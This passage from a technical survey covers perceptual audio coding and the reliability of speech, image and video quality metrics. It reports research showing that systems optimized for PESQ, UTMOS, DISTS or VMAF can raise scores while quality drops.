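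Encoders can give the difficult block extra bits from a reserve saved on easier ones, but Herre and Johnston point out that very percussive music would need an unrealistically large reserve. Most encoders also switch to shorter blocks around a click, typically from 2,048 samples to 256, or from 43 milliseconds to 5 at the common rate of 48,000 samples a second. MP3 gains less from switching because its filters still spread the noise over 18.6 milliseconds.

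Short blocks separate frequencies less well, so they need more bits for the same quality. They are also a poor remedy in speech, where the vocal cords pulse about every 8 milliseconds. Switching from short blocks to long ones and back takes 30 to 60 milliseconds, so the encoder would have to use short blocks almost all the time.

Herre and Johnston proposed temporal noise shaping, which AAC adopted. The encoder predicts each value in the spectrum from its neighbours in frequency and rounds only the prediction error. When the decoder reverses the prediction, the noise rises and falls with the music, so most of the noise around a click coincides with the click, which masks it. The total noise in the spectrum does not change.

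### Noise that two ears can separate

Suzanne Vega's song "Tom's Diner" is almost the same in both stereo channels. Brandenburg and colleagues recall that they coded it in good quality with a mono coder. When they used two mono coders, one for each channel, at twice the total bit rate, the result sounded much worse.

Vega's voice is nearly identical at both ears, so listeners hear it in the middle. The two coders make unrelated rounding errors, so listeners hear the resulting noise spread out to the left and right. The auditory system uses this difference in position to separate the noise from the voice. Noise that the voice would mask in one channel played alone can therefore become audible when both channels play together, an effect called binaural unmasking.

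Johnston and Herre, in *Binaural Unmasking*, demonstrate the effect over headphones with a 400 Hz tone in noise that is the same at both ears. When the tone is also the same at both ears, listeners cannot hear it at 9 dB below the noise. Reversing its phase at one ear makes it audible at the same level. The masking threshold can fall by up to 15 dB. By the 5.5 dB rule, noise at 60 dB would hide a tone at 54.5 dB, but with the threshold 15 dB lower, people could hear a tone at about 40 dB. The full effect occurs only at 500 Hz and below, though a weaker effect persists up to 2–3 kHz. The effect is much smaller when a tone masks noise.

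Mid/side coding largely solves the problem for songs like this one. The encoder stores the sum and difference of the left and right channels instead of the channels themselves. For a nearly mono song, the difference is close to zero and takes few bits. Rounding errors in the sum reach both ears equally, so the noise stays in the middle, behind the voice. Encoders commonly use the stricter of the left and right thresholds in each band, and according to *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, quality does not suffer without an explicit model of binaural hearing.

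Stereo coding can also cause audible errors without adding any noise. Johnston and Herre describe a Lou Reed recording, "Dorita", that seemed to lose its high frequencies after coding, although each channel sounded normal when played alone. The coder had in effect randomized how the loudness of the high frequencies varied between the channels. Listeners apparently stopped hearing those frequencies as part of the guitar, and the high frequencies came back when the engineers corrected the variations. A masking threshold could not have predicted this, because it only predicts whether people will hear added sound.

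### What listeners could not hear

Johnston ran a formal test of his coder on 14 pieces of music, from harpsichord to hard rock, at 128 kbit/s in mono. Forty-three people, including speech researchers and members of an audiophile club, heard pairs of two-second excerpts and tried to pick the original. They picked it 47% of the time. Many complained that everything sounded the same, and the few who were sure they had found differences did no better than chance.

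The test included two organ excerpts with noise added 60 dB below the music, and listeners picked the clean version 87% of the time on those trials. So they were paying attention, and the test could reveal some faint faults, at least when the music did not mask them.

A score of 47% is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The design implies more than 4,600 judgments, and that many independent guesses would be very unlikely to produce a score this low. Some listeners may have heard a difference and mistaken the coded version for the original. But the listeners heard the same recorded sequence of trials, so shared guessing habits could also explain the result. Either way, any audible difference was slight.

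The test was easier to pass than the ITU's test for small impairments because listeners could not switch between versions or repeat an excerpt. Both ears also received the same signal, which left little opportunity for binaural unmasking. The coder had 4 bits per sample available, although by its estimate it needed at most about 3.1, and usually fewer than 2, to keep the noise at the threshold. The result therefore supports the hearing model with a safety margin, but is weaker evidence about whether listeners would fail to hear noise exactly at the threshold. Informal listening suggested that 3 bits per sample, or 96 kbit/s, might also be enough.

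Brandenburg puts the most efficient stereo bitrate at about 128 kbit/s for MP3 and about 96 kbit/s for AAC. Quality drops quickly below these rates and improves only slowly above them. He also warns that many coding faults become audible only after long practice. People who listen to compressed music every day get that practice, so he argues that engineers should tune encoders for expert listeners from the start.

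### Neural codecs and the older measures

Neural audio codecs replace some or all of this design with trained networks. *Lightweight Neural Prediction for MDCT-Based Perceptual Audio Coding* (2026) adds a small network to a conventional codec. The network predicts the spectrum, so the codec has less to store. Seventeen trained listeners compared the results in a MUSHRA test, in which people score several versions from 0 to 100 against the original, including a hidden copy of the original and a deliberately muffled one. All the codecs ran at about 110 kbit/s in mono.

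With short blocks of 512 samples, the network raised the average score by 28 points. Much of that gain offset the inefficiency of short blocks, since the network scored only 6 points higher than a conventional codec with 2,048-sample blocks. A simpler linear predictor scored 11 points lower than the network. The network also scored better on computed measures, including the noise-to-mask ratio, so the classic idea of comparing noise with the masking threshold still works for a codec that is mostly conventional.

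Fully neural codecs are harder to measure because their decoders generate a new waveform from a very compact code, and its differences from the original may not resemble added noise. In *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (2025), people recruited online scored conventional and neural speech codecs, including a neural one at only 1 kbit/s. Three established measures, PESQ, POLQA and ViSQOL, followed the listeners' scores better for conventional codecs and systematically underrated the neural ones. SCOREQ, a newer measure, was reliable for both.

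The three older measures compare the output with the original, so they probably penalize small changes in timing or detail that listeners do not mind. This error is the opposite of missing audible noise, but it could still lead an engineer to choose a conventional codec over a neural one that people prefer.

Perceptual Evaluation of Audio Quality (PEAQ) is the ITU's standard measure for music codecs. The European Broadcasting Union notes that PEAQ's designers built it for the ITU's small-impairment scale and that early versions were unreliable on large faults. *Evaluation of Audio Compression Codecs* (2025) also calls PEAQ imperfect, but reports that its total noise-to-mask ratio measures codec quality well when combined with the overall score from PEAQ's advanced version.

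*Evaluating Objective Speech Quality Metrics for Neural Audio Codecs* (Lanzendörfer and Grötschla, 2025) compared widely used measures of neural speech codec quality with listeners' scores from a MUSHRA test on high-fidelity speech. Some of the measures agreed well with the listeners, but others did poorly at capturing the distortions that mattered.

The broadest of these comparisons, *Assessing speech quality metrics for evaluation of neural audio codecs* (Mack, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2025), checked 45 measures against listeners' scores for clean speech in 17 codec conditions. Neural-network measures agreed best with the listeners. But those that worked without the original recording tended to level off at high quality, so they are least useful for telling a very good codec from one that listeners cannot distinguish from the original.

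## What happens when a speech quality score becomes the training goal?

Engineers usually compute a quality score for a codec after building it, but many speech enhancement researchers also train their systems to raise the score. A simpler training goal is to minimize mean squared error, the average squared difference between the samples of the output and those of the clean recording. Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) argue in *Learning with Learned Loss Function* that squared error poorly reflects human hearing. They trained a model on an approximation of PESQ instead, and it scored 0.18 higher on PESQ than a model trained on squared error, with no loss of intelligibility.

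A model trained to raise PESQ, a score designed to predict human ratings of speech quality, will usually raise it whether or not the speech sounds better. The case for this kind of training therefore depends on listening tests, even though a goal that follows human ratings seems a better guide than one that ignores hearing.

### How PESQ computes a score

PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) first aligns the processed recording with the clean original in level and time, because a slight delay or drop in volume is not distortion. An auditory transform then converts both recordings into an approximation of what the ear registers at each moment and frequency. PESQ combines the remaining differences, called disturbances, across frequency and time, and maps the total to a predicted rating between about 1 and 4.5.

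The ITU designed the measure for telephone networks, but *Single-Microphone Speech Enhancement and Separation Using Deep Learning*, a 2018 thesis, notes that it later proved to correlate reasonably well with the quality of enhanced speech. The ITU deleted the standard, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), in January 2024 and refers users to its successor, POLQA, which works similarly but suits modern networks better.

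Researchers have mostly stayed with PESQ. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found over 4,600 Google Scholar results for PESQ in 2024 and little more than 100 for POLQA. They attribute this gap mainly to the many free implementations of PESQ. The most common version still contains a filter error that the ITU acknowledged in 2018. The error lowers predicted ratings by about 0.8 on average, and correcting it can change a score by as much as 1.3 points, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

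### A high score for speech that sounded worse than the noise

In 2024, de Oliveira and colleagues trained the same network with different goals. One version was trained to minimize squared error, and another, the PESQetarian described earlier, was trained only to get a high PESQ score. Training requires calculating how each small change in the output would affect the score. Standard PESQ doesn't allow this, so they used torch-pesq, a slightly modified version that does.

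| Recording | PESQ | POLQA | Signal-to-distortion ratio | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | 1.97 | 3.11 | 8.4 dB | 8.3% |
| Trained on squared error | 2.78 | 3.87 | 18.8 dB | 7.6% |
| Trained on PESQ alone | 3.82 | 1.46 | −19.8 dB | 8.5% |

The signal-to-distortion ratio compares the power of the clean speech in the output with the power of everything else. At −19.8 dB, everything else has about 95 times the power of the speech. POLQA requires about three seconds of speech, so its averages cover only a little over half of the recordings. The fall from 3.11 to 1.46 is too large for the missing recordings to matter much.

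In the listening test, the ten audio experts rated ten recordings on a scale from 0 to 100. For each one, they heard the clean speech, the noisy input and the outputs of three models, unlabeled and in random order. They preferred the model trained on squared error to the other two and rated the PESQetarian worst of all, probably because it added high-pitched artifacts. The word error rate, measured with a speech recognizer, hardly changed, so a researcher who had checked only PESQ and intelligibility would have missed the problem.

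### How one sample raised PESQ to 3.46

To look for more loopholes, the researchers trained a third model to raise PESQ while making the distortion as large as possible. It learned to start each recording with a click so loud that listeners could not hear the rest.

The researchers then tried the click without any network. They replaced only the first sample of each noisy recording with the value 666. The average PESQ score rose from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have been the fourth-best result on a public leaderboard in June 2024, although all the noise was still there.

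The trick works because of two steps in the calculation. PESQ estimates a recording's level by adding up the squares of its samples. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples whose squares average 0.01 and total 480. A single sample of 666 adds 443,556. If we ignore the filtering that comes first, the estimated power is about 925 times too high, an error of about 30 dB. PESQ therefore misaligns the level badly and severely underestimates the disturbance in the rest of the recording.

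PESQ does not penalize the click itself, though it should count as an enormous disturbance. PESQ analyses sound in short frames and multiplies each frame by a window, a curve that rises from zero and falls back to zero. The click is on the first sample of the recording, where the window is zero, so it drops out of the comparison after it has already distorted the level estimate.

De Oliveira and colleagues repaired the level estimate in torch-pesq by replacing the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. One extreme value among 48,000 hardly changes a percentile, so the click lost almost all its effect. The repaired version still correlated at 0.973 with real PESQ scores.

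The repair fixes only the level estimate, so it leaves open the different loophole that the PESQetarian used to score 3.82. A network's random starting values and how the researchers weight its goals also affect which loopholes it learns to exploit, so another training run may lead it to exploit others.

Finding them doesn't require a neural network either. In the 25,000-step experiment mentioned earlier, the researchers separately adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings to maximize torch-pesq. They left the first and last few hundred samples of each alone to rule out the click. Standard PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The researchers heard distortions and stronger noise than in the original recordings.

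An exact copy of the clean recording would have been a legitimate solution, since it has no disturbance at all, but the search started from the noisy recording and reached a different high-scoring sound. For some recordings, standard PESQ eventually began to fall while torch-pesq kept improving. The search had started to raise the torch-pesq score through small differences between two programs that are meant to compute the same score.

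### PESQ as one term among several

Engineers rarely train a practical system on PESQ alone, so the PESQetarian may seem an unfair test. They normally combine PESQ with other goals that keep the output close to the clean speech. De Oliveira and colleagues tested this practice in their 2026 study, using two existing systems.

The first, SB-SGMSE+, is the speech model described earlier, trained with zero, moderate or high weight on the PESQ term. The second, SEMamba, came in two versions. In one of them, a second network learns to predict PESQ, and the enhancement model has the extra goal of raising that prediction.

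Twelve audio experts listened to pairs of recordings in a soundproof booth, without knowing which system had produced each recording, and chose the one in each pair that sounded better overall. Each expert judged 56 pairs, eight of which were for training or attention checks. That left 576 judgments from all twelve experts for the comparison.

For SB-SGMSE+, the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to convert the choices into a strength for each version. In this model, a version with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* in a/(a + b) of comparisons. The table gives the strengths beside two computed scores. The "familiar" recordings come from the same dataset as the training data, and the "unfamiliar" ones come from a different, harder dataset.

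| PESQ term | PESQ, familiar | PESQ, unfamiliar | POLQA, familiar | POLQA, unfamiliar | Strength with listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 1.85 | 4.32 | 2.98 | 0.534 |
| Moderate | 3.56 | 2.26 | 4.40 | 3.13 | 0.371 |
| High | 3.73 | 2.32 | 4.22 | 2.77 | 0.095 |

PESQ ranks the three versions in the opposite order to the listeners. Based on the fitted strengths, listeners would prefer the version without PESQ to the high-PESQ version about 85% of the time, but to the moderate version only about 59% of the time. For SEMamba, listeners also preferred the version without the PESQ goal, and a result that lopsided would be unlikely if they had no preference (p = .030).

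On recordings like the training data, listeners were nearly indifferent between no PESQ term and a moderate one, and between the two versions of SEMamba. On unfamiliar recordings, the versions of both systems without PESQ won about 15 percentage points more of their comparisons. An engineer who tested only on recordings like the training data could easily conclude that a moderate PESQ term does no harm.

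The two systems seem to have gone wrong on unfamiliar recordings for different reasons. SB-SGMSE+ still achieved higher PESQ scores there when trained with the PESQ term, but that goal didn't match what listeners wanted. SEMamba's PESQ score was lower with the term (2.16) than without it (2.21). The network that predicted PESQ had seen only the training dataset. For the SEMamba version trained with it, the network's average prediction was off by 0.08 on familiar recordings and by 0.41 on unfamiliar ones, so SEMamba had learned from a poor approximation of PESQ, which itself only approximates listeners' judgments.

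Other computed scores would have revealed only part of the problem. POLQA ranked the high-PESQ version last, as listeners did, but it ranked the moderate version first on both datasets. Many papers also report three composite measures, CSIG, CBAK and COVL. PESQ is an input to all three, so they are not independent confirmation, though they can look like it. In this experiment, PESQ accounted for 59%, 69% and 91% of their variance, respectively, and COVL, which measures overall quality, rose along with PESQ.

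### What is left of the case for perceptual training

Fu and colleagues were right that squared error ignores much of what matters to a listener, and these experiments don't contradict that. The weak step in the argument is inferring that speech with a higher PESQ score will sound better because PESQ agrees with listeners.

Torcoli and colleagues found that, in two listening tests of enhanced speech, wideband PESQ correlated with listeners' ratings at between 0.73 and 0.85, depending on the test and on how they handled stereo. In a third test, which included a system optimized for PESQ, the correlation was 0.28. The tests used different recordings and systems, so optimization may not explain the whole drop, but the researchers think PESQ had been "overfitted (or *fooled*)".

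The 2024 and 2026 experiments came from one research group in Hamburg. Both used small panels of experts, who may object to faults that other people would ignore, and both concern a single measure from 2001. A better measure might make a better goal, and the obvious candidates are networks trained on large collections of human ratings.

### Predictors that learned from human ratings

DNSMOS, NISQA and UTMOS are networks of this kind. All three are no-reference metrics, so engineers can also use them to train text-to-speech systems. *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), for example, uses the rating that UTMOS predicts as the reward.

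UTMOS scores closely match listeners' ratings of ordinary synthetic speech, but *Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) shows that a recording can be ruined without lowering its score. Huang and Toda started with 30 clean utterances and searched for changes that moved the signal as far as possible from the original while keeping the score the same. When the search worked directly on the audio samples, its first step buried the speech in white noise and the score collapsed. Later steps made tiny adjustments to the noise until the score was high again, though the noise remained.

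Huang and Toda tracked the damage with PESQ, which worked well here. In a listening test on a related attack, which tried to lower the UTMOS score without harming the speech, average PESQ scores correlated at 0.96 with fourteen listeners' average ratings. Nobody had optimized those recordings for PESQ. Similarly, Huang and Toda still consider UTMOS usable for evaluating finished systems but potentially very unreliable as a training goal.

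Speech quality predictors differ in how easily an optimizer can inflate their scores. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained a program to make small changes to speech that raise a predictor's score. They counted a change as successful when the predicted rating rose by more than 0.3 and at least one independent measure, such as intelligibility or word errors, got worse by a set margin. The program succeeded on 90% of utterances against NISQA, 14% against DNSMOS and 6% against UTMOS.

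The low figure for UTMOS is compatible with Huang and Toda's result, because their search could use the predictor's internal calculations and had no fixed limit on the size of the change. Alavi and Williamson made mild changes and ran no listening test, so people might not have noticed many of the changes. Such tests also depend heavily on chance, since five attacking programs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 0% to 38% against the same predictor.

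The same study tried to repair a predictor by retraining it on the altered speech that had fooled it. After two rounds, the success rate of newly trained attackers fell from 23% to 2%. But retraining on random changes worked just as well, and a stronger attack on the waveform still succeeded nearly every time. As with the percentile repair for PESQ, fixing one weakness left others. This time, the repair also reduced the predictor's agreement with human rankings on unfamiliar kinds of speech, which had dropped from 0.73 to 0.64 after a third round.

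### Rewarding several scores at once

Most researchers now try to remedy this by combining scores, hoping that a trick that inflates one will lower another. In *FlowSE-GRPO*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) first trained an enhancement model on DNSMOS alone. Its score rose from 3.36 to about 3.59, a gain they call implausible and treat as a sign that the model was exploiting the score. They then rewarded DNSMOS together with measures of whether the voice still sounded like the same speaker and whether the content survived. All three scores improved, but DNSMOS still reached 3.55, almost as high as the level they had found implausible. Without a listening test, nobody can tell whether the combined reward solved the problem.

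In *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained four new models from one speech enhancement model. Three each used a single reward: DNSMOS, UTMOS or the accuracy of a speech recognizer's transcript. The fourth used the sum of all three. They then asked 21 people to listen to a degraded recording and two enhanced versions of it, and to pick the better of the two.

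The version trained on DNSMOS alone came last and won only about a third of its comparisons with the original model, so the extra training had made the speech worse. The version trained with the combined reward came first, beating the original model 71% of the time. That result is the best evidence here that training on perceptual scores can produce speech that people prefer.

The test was small, however, with each person judging ten pairs for a total of about 210 votes across ten possible pairings. Some results are also inconsistent. The version rewarded only for accurate transcripts ranked second overall, yet it lost to the original model in 60% of their direct comparisons. The version trained on the combined reward beat the transcript-only version by just 52.5% to 47.5%, so the test can't show whether adding the two quality predictors helped.

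## What do viewers see when images and video are tuned to a quality score?

Researchers who train speech systems on a quality score mostly use PESQ, but image researchers can choose from dozens of scores built on quite different principles. They can therefore train the same network separately on different scores and compare how each affects a picture.

### What the scores compute

The simplest score is mean squared error, the average squared difference between matching pixels. Training on it produces blur. Suppose a network is enlarging a small picture, and a pixel at an edge is equally likely to be black (0) or white (100). Predicting black gives an average squared error of 5,000, because the error is 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half. Predicting grey (50) always gives 2,500. The network therefore learns to make the edge grey, although the edge in the real picture is sharp.

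SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two pictures. For an original patch x and an altered patch y, it multiplies two fractions:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁) × (2σₓᵧ + c₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the denominators away from zero. The first fraction equals 1 when the patches are equally bright, and the second equals 1 when their pixels vary together and by the same amount. MS-SSIM repeats the comparison at several resolutions.

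LPIPS measures how much the two pictures differ in the activity they cause inside a recognition network. DISTS also uses such a network, but compares each of its feature maps using fractions like those of SSIM, computed from averages over the whole picture. It is meant to tolerate swapping one patch of grass for another, which few viewers would mind.

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the original's information a viewer could still extract from the altered picture. VMAF, Netflix's video score, combines VIF at four levels of detail with measures of lost detail and motion. Netflix fitted the combination to viewers' ratings of compressed and rescaled video.

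Ding, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, described most of the faults in this table after training networks on the scores:

| Score used as the goal | What it mainly compares | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Squared or absolute error | Pixels | Blur |
| MS-SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure of patches | Blur, some colour errors |
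| FSIM, GMSD, VSI | Strength of local edges | Ringing, or ripples beside edges |
| VIF | Surviving information | Too much contrast |
| LPIPS, DISTS | Features in a recognition network | Invented texture, noise left in smooth areas |
| VMAF | Surviving information, detail and motion | Oversharpening, too much contrast |

GMSD has a particularly clear loophole. It computes the error at each pixel and scores the picture by how much that error varies, so a large error that is the same everywhere gets a perfect score.

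### Searching for a picture that the score already knows

Ding and colleagues first tested 17 full-reference metrics on an easy problem. For each metric, a program started from white noise or a JPEG-compressed copy of a photograph and adjusted that image to make the metric's distance from the original photograph as small as possible. The original is always a perfect solution, so a metric suitable for optimization should lead the program to it.

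All 17 searches ended with much better scores. Four metrics (MS-SSIM, DISTS, PAMSE and NLPD) led the search back to the photograph, but many of the others led to a picture that looked worse than the starting image. With DeepIQA and PieAPP, two metrics based on neural networks, the program started from an ordinary JPEG and made it visibly worse while the score improved.

The researchers attribute the difference to what each metric discards. MS-SSIM and DISTS give different internal values to different pictures, so only the photograph has a distance of zero. For the metrics that failed, many other pictures, called model metamers, also have a distance of zero, so the program can end at any of them instead of the photograph. Starting from the JPEG usually preserved more of the scene than starting from noise, because the JPEG already had roughly the right brightness throughout.

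### Forty-four networks and 25 viewers

Passing this test shows only that the correct picture has the best score. In practice, a network usually can't recover the correct picture, because noise, blur or compression has destroyed part of it. The score then determines which kind of imperfect picture the network produces.

Ding and colleagues therefore kept ten of the metrics, added mean absolute error, and trained a network with each of the eleven for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging a picture fourfold (super-resolution) and compression. All 44 networks trained first on absolute error and then on their assigned metric. Twenty-five students aged 18 to 22 compared outputs for 20 photographs. They saw two outputs with the original between them and chose the better one, with no time limit and the option to zoom in.

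The table gives Bradley-Terry strengths for six of the eleven metrics, this time on a logarithmic scale. If two strengths differ by d, viewers are expected to choose the version with the higher strength in a fraction 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) of comparisons.

| Training goal | Noise removal | Blur removal | Super-resolution | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.53 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.70 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
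| LPIPS | 0.45 | 3.10 | 1.88 | 2.35 |
| DISTS | 0.39 | 3.23 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| VIF | −0.51 | −0.79 | −1.37 | −1.64 |
| GMSD | −2.04 | −2.75 | −1.85 | −2.06 |

Perceptual training clearly helped with blur. Viewers would choose the version trained with DISTS over the one trained with absolute error an estimated 95% of the time, compared with 81% for super-resolution and 75% for compression. For noise removal, they would slightly prefer absolute error, because LPIPS and DISTS can score leftover noise as if it were fine texture.

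Most of the other perceptual scores did worse than the simple pixel error they were supposed to improve on. MS-SSIM was never significantly better than absolute error, although it agrees far better with human ratings in the standard databases. GMSD came last or second to last in all four tasks, even though its correlation with human ratings on LIVE, one of those databases, is 0.96, compared with 0.93 for LPIPS.

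In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric got a better average score on that metric than the ten networks trained on the others. But GMSD's ranking of the eleven networks for each task had almost no relation to the viewers' ranking (a correlation of 0.13 at most). DISTS's rankings were similar to the viewers', with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89, except in noise removal, where the correlation was only 0.35.

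The researchers who ran the study also designed DISTS, so the results call for some caution, although the viewers did not know the study's purpose. The faults also depend on the network and its starting point. Every network began from the same absolute-error solution, so tuning to a metric had less chance to produce severe faults than if training had started from scratch.

### Are the best assessors the best training goals?

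The problem with GMSD could be specific to its design. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested metrics more systematically in *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*. They built six versions of DISTS that differed only in the recognition network inside, one of which was untrained, with random weights. They measured how well each version's scores matched human ratings in four databases, then used each version to train the same super-resolution network.

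They tried several combinations of training goals. In the table below, the middle column is for training on the metric alone, and the last column is for training on a mixture of the metric, absolute error and an adversarial term. The adversarial term comes from a second network that learns during training to distinguish the outputs from real photographs. The output scores run from 1 to 100.

| Network inside the metric | Correlation with human ratings | Output score, metric alone | Output score, full mixture |
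|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.5 | 61.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.9 | 62.1 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 58.0 | 57.9 |

The random network was the worst assessor and the second-best training goal when used alone. ResNet-50 was the second-best assessor and the second-worst training goal. Across all six, the rank correlation between the first two columns of figures is only 0.2.

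With the full mixture, the two rankings agree much better (0.89), which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that adversarial training weakens the link. But the five trained versions are within two points of each other, so their order hardly matters. With the adversarial term, the choice of metric makes little difference as long as the metric is reasonably good.

The adversarial term may help because the second network changes during training and can learn to detect whatever artifact the first is currently producing, while a fixed metric keeps missing the same ones. In this experiment, the adversarial term greatly reduced the checkerboard patterns left by the VGG-16 version. Adversarial networks like this are still poor measures of quality in general. Ding and colleagues found that the output of one correlated at just 0.37 with human ratings on LIVE.

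No people judged the pictures in the 2025 study. Its output scores are averages from four no-reference predictors, which sometimes disagree. For the CLIP-ViT version used alone, one predictor gave 28 and another 59. One predictor scored several enlarged pictures slightly above the real photographs. The finding that assessment and training are different tasks agrees with what Ding's viewers chose, but the exact order of the six versions could change if people judged them.

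### Small edits that raise a score

A developer can exploit a metric without training a whole system on it. Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, trained a network with only 32,707 weights to alter photographs just before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score higher. Anyone could add this network to an encoder without slowing the encoder much.

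The researchers then showed 531 people pairs of compressed pictures, one of which had been altered before compression, and asked which was better. The altered picture usually scored higher on the metrics, but people usually did not prefer it.

| Metric under attack | Altered picture scored higher by the metric | Altered picture chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
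| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

The test used only a small selection of pictures, so the percentages are rough. It also shows that LPIPS and DISTS, which succeeded in Ding's experiment, do not succeed in every use. Ding's experiment used networks to restore damaged photographs, whereas the small network in this test could alter a good photograph in any way that improved the score.

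The alteration often lowered scores on other metrics, which made it detectable. PSNR, which is squared error on a decibel scale, and SSIM were the best detectors, although both agree poorly with human ratings. DISTS was a poor check on LPIPS, perhaps because the two have a similar structure. A second metric is therefore a better check if it works differently from the first, even if it is less accurate on ordinary pictures.

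No-reference predictors don't compare an image with an original, so they do even less to keep the optimized image close to it. In *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) changed a photograph's pixels solely to maximize its predicted quality. They did this with four predictors, and each time the predicted quality rose while the picture acquired annoying distortions.

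Their main experiment looked for the reverse error, a large change in the score that people cannot see. A program maximized

−D(x, x₀) + λ(f(x) − f₀)²

where x₀ is the starting picture, D is a full-reference metric, f is the predictor and f₀ is the average human rating of x₀. For each picture they used 32 values of λ, which gave a series of versions from nearly untouched to badly damaged. Fifteen people then saw each version and its original for a second apiece and answered whether the two looked different. From the versions that people failed to distinguish 75% of the time, the researchers kept the one that moved the predictor most.

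Altered pictures fooled all four predictors, but those that fooled one generally did not fool the others. The researchers had people make the final choice because they did not trust any computational model to judge what is visible, which is a good reason to take the result seriously. However, viewers could answer only yes or no, so cautious viewers may have called some visibly altered pictures identical.

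### Why sharpening raises VMAF

Video companies use VMAF to compare encoders, so an encoder that inflates its score can rank higher without compressing any better. According to *VMAF*, Netflix's public page for the project, the industry group behind the AV1 video format uses the VMAF software as its standard testing tool.

Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, a Netflix memo, explains how enhancement gets into the score. VIF models each small region of the altered picture as the original multiplied by a gain g, plus noise. Compression usually blurs, which makes g less than 1. Raising the contrast by half makes g equal to 1.5 and adds no noise. If we write r for the strength of the original signal relative to the noise in the viewer's own visual system, then for a region without added noise

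VIF = log₂(1 + g²r) / log₂(1 + r)

With r = 15, the original carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The version with more contrast carries log₂ 34.75, or about 5.1 bits, so its VIF is 1.28, higher than a perfect copy's 1.0. The same change lowers the SSIM score, because SSIM's second fraction falls to about 0.92.

The measure of lost detail works similarly. It splits the altered picture into restored detail and added impairments. Normally no detail can count for more than it did in the original, but there is an exception for contrast enhancement. If sharpening raises a detail's strength from 10 to 15, all 15 count as restored. VMAF also left out the part of the original method that penalizes added impairments.

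Netflix let VMAF give credit for enhancement because viewers often like a moderate amount of it, but VMAF also gives credit when an engineer overdoes it. In 2020 Netflix introduced VMAF NEG, for "no enhancement gain", which caps g at 1 and removes the exception for detail. Li's memo compares VMAF and VMAF NEG on the first frame of a standard test clip. The figures are from before the final step, which reduces any score above 100 to 100.

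| Version of the frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Contrast spread out (histogram equalization) | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed by Google's encoder | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| The same, with the encoder's VMAF setting on | 104.8 | 87.7 |

Ordinary VMAF scores the sharpened frame higher than an exact copy of the original. It also scores the encoder's output higher with the special VMAF setting than with the normal one, whereas NEG scores it lower. Siniukov and colleagues cite the setting's developers, who reported that altering the video before compression saved 37.9% of the bits at equal VMAF, while better decisions during compression saved only 4.7%.

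On two collections of ordinary compressed video, NEG matched viewers' judgments as well as VMAF did, though its scores were typically one to three points lower. *VMAF-NEG*, a guide from the software company Fora Soft, recommends standard VMAF for predicting viewers' opinions and NEG for comparing encoders. This makes sense because NEG is designed to exclude improvements that viewers might see and like.

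### What tests of VMAF and NEG found

Whether enhancement raises VMAF depends on the video. In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (2019), sharpening did not raise VMAF on a clip of a running crowd. The follow-up, *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (2021), tried several kinds of preprocessing and raised VMAF by as much as 63% with a form of local contrast enhancement. When people compared the results, the videos with raised VMAF mostly looked the same as before or worse.

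NEG was harder to inflate, but sharpening combined with gamma correction, which changes the brightness of the midtones, raised it by 5.9% on average and by up to 23.6%. The gain exceeded 5% in 15 of 22 videos. Siniukov and colleagues note that NEG resisted this approach until they compressed the videos after altering them.

This may be because the cap applies only when g is above 1, and compression pushes g below 1. If compression alone would lower g to 0.8, but sharpening first keeps it at 0.96, the score rises and the cap never applies.

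Optimizing an image directly for a quality score can do more damage than applying a sharpening filter. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) describes a search that produced an image with a VMAF score of 100 but noticeably poor visual quality. The researchers also tried to restore an image by raising only the finest level of VIF. The image still looked noisy when that value reached 1, the value of a perfect copy, and the obvious noise disappeared only at about 1.6.

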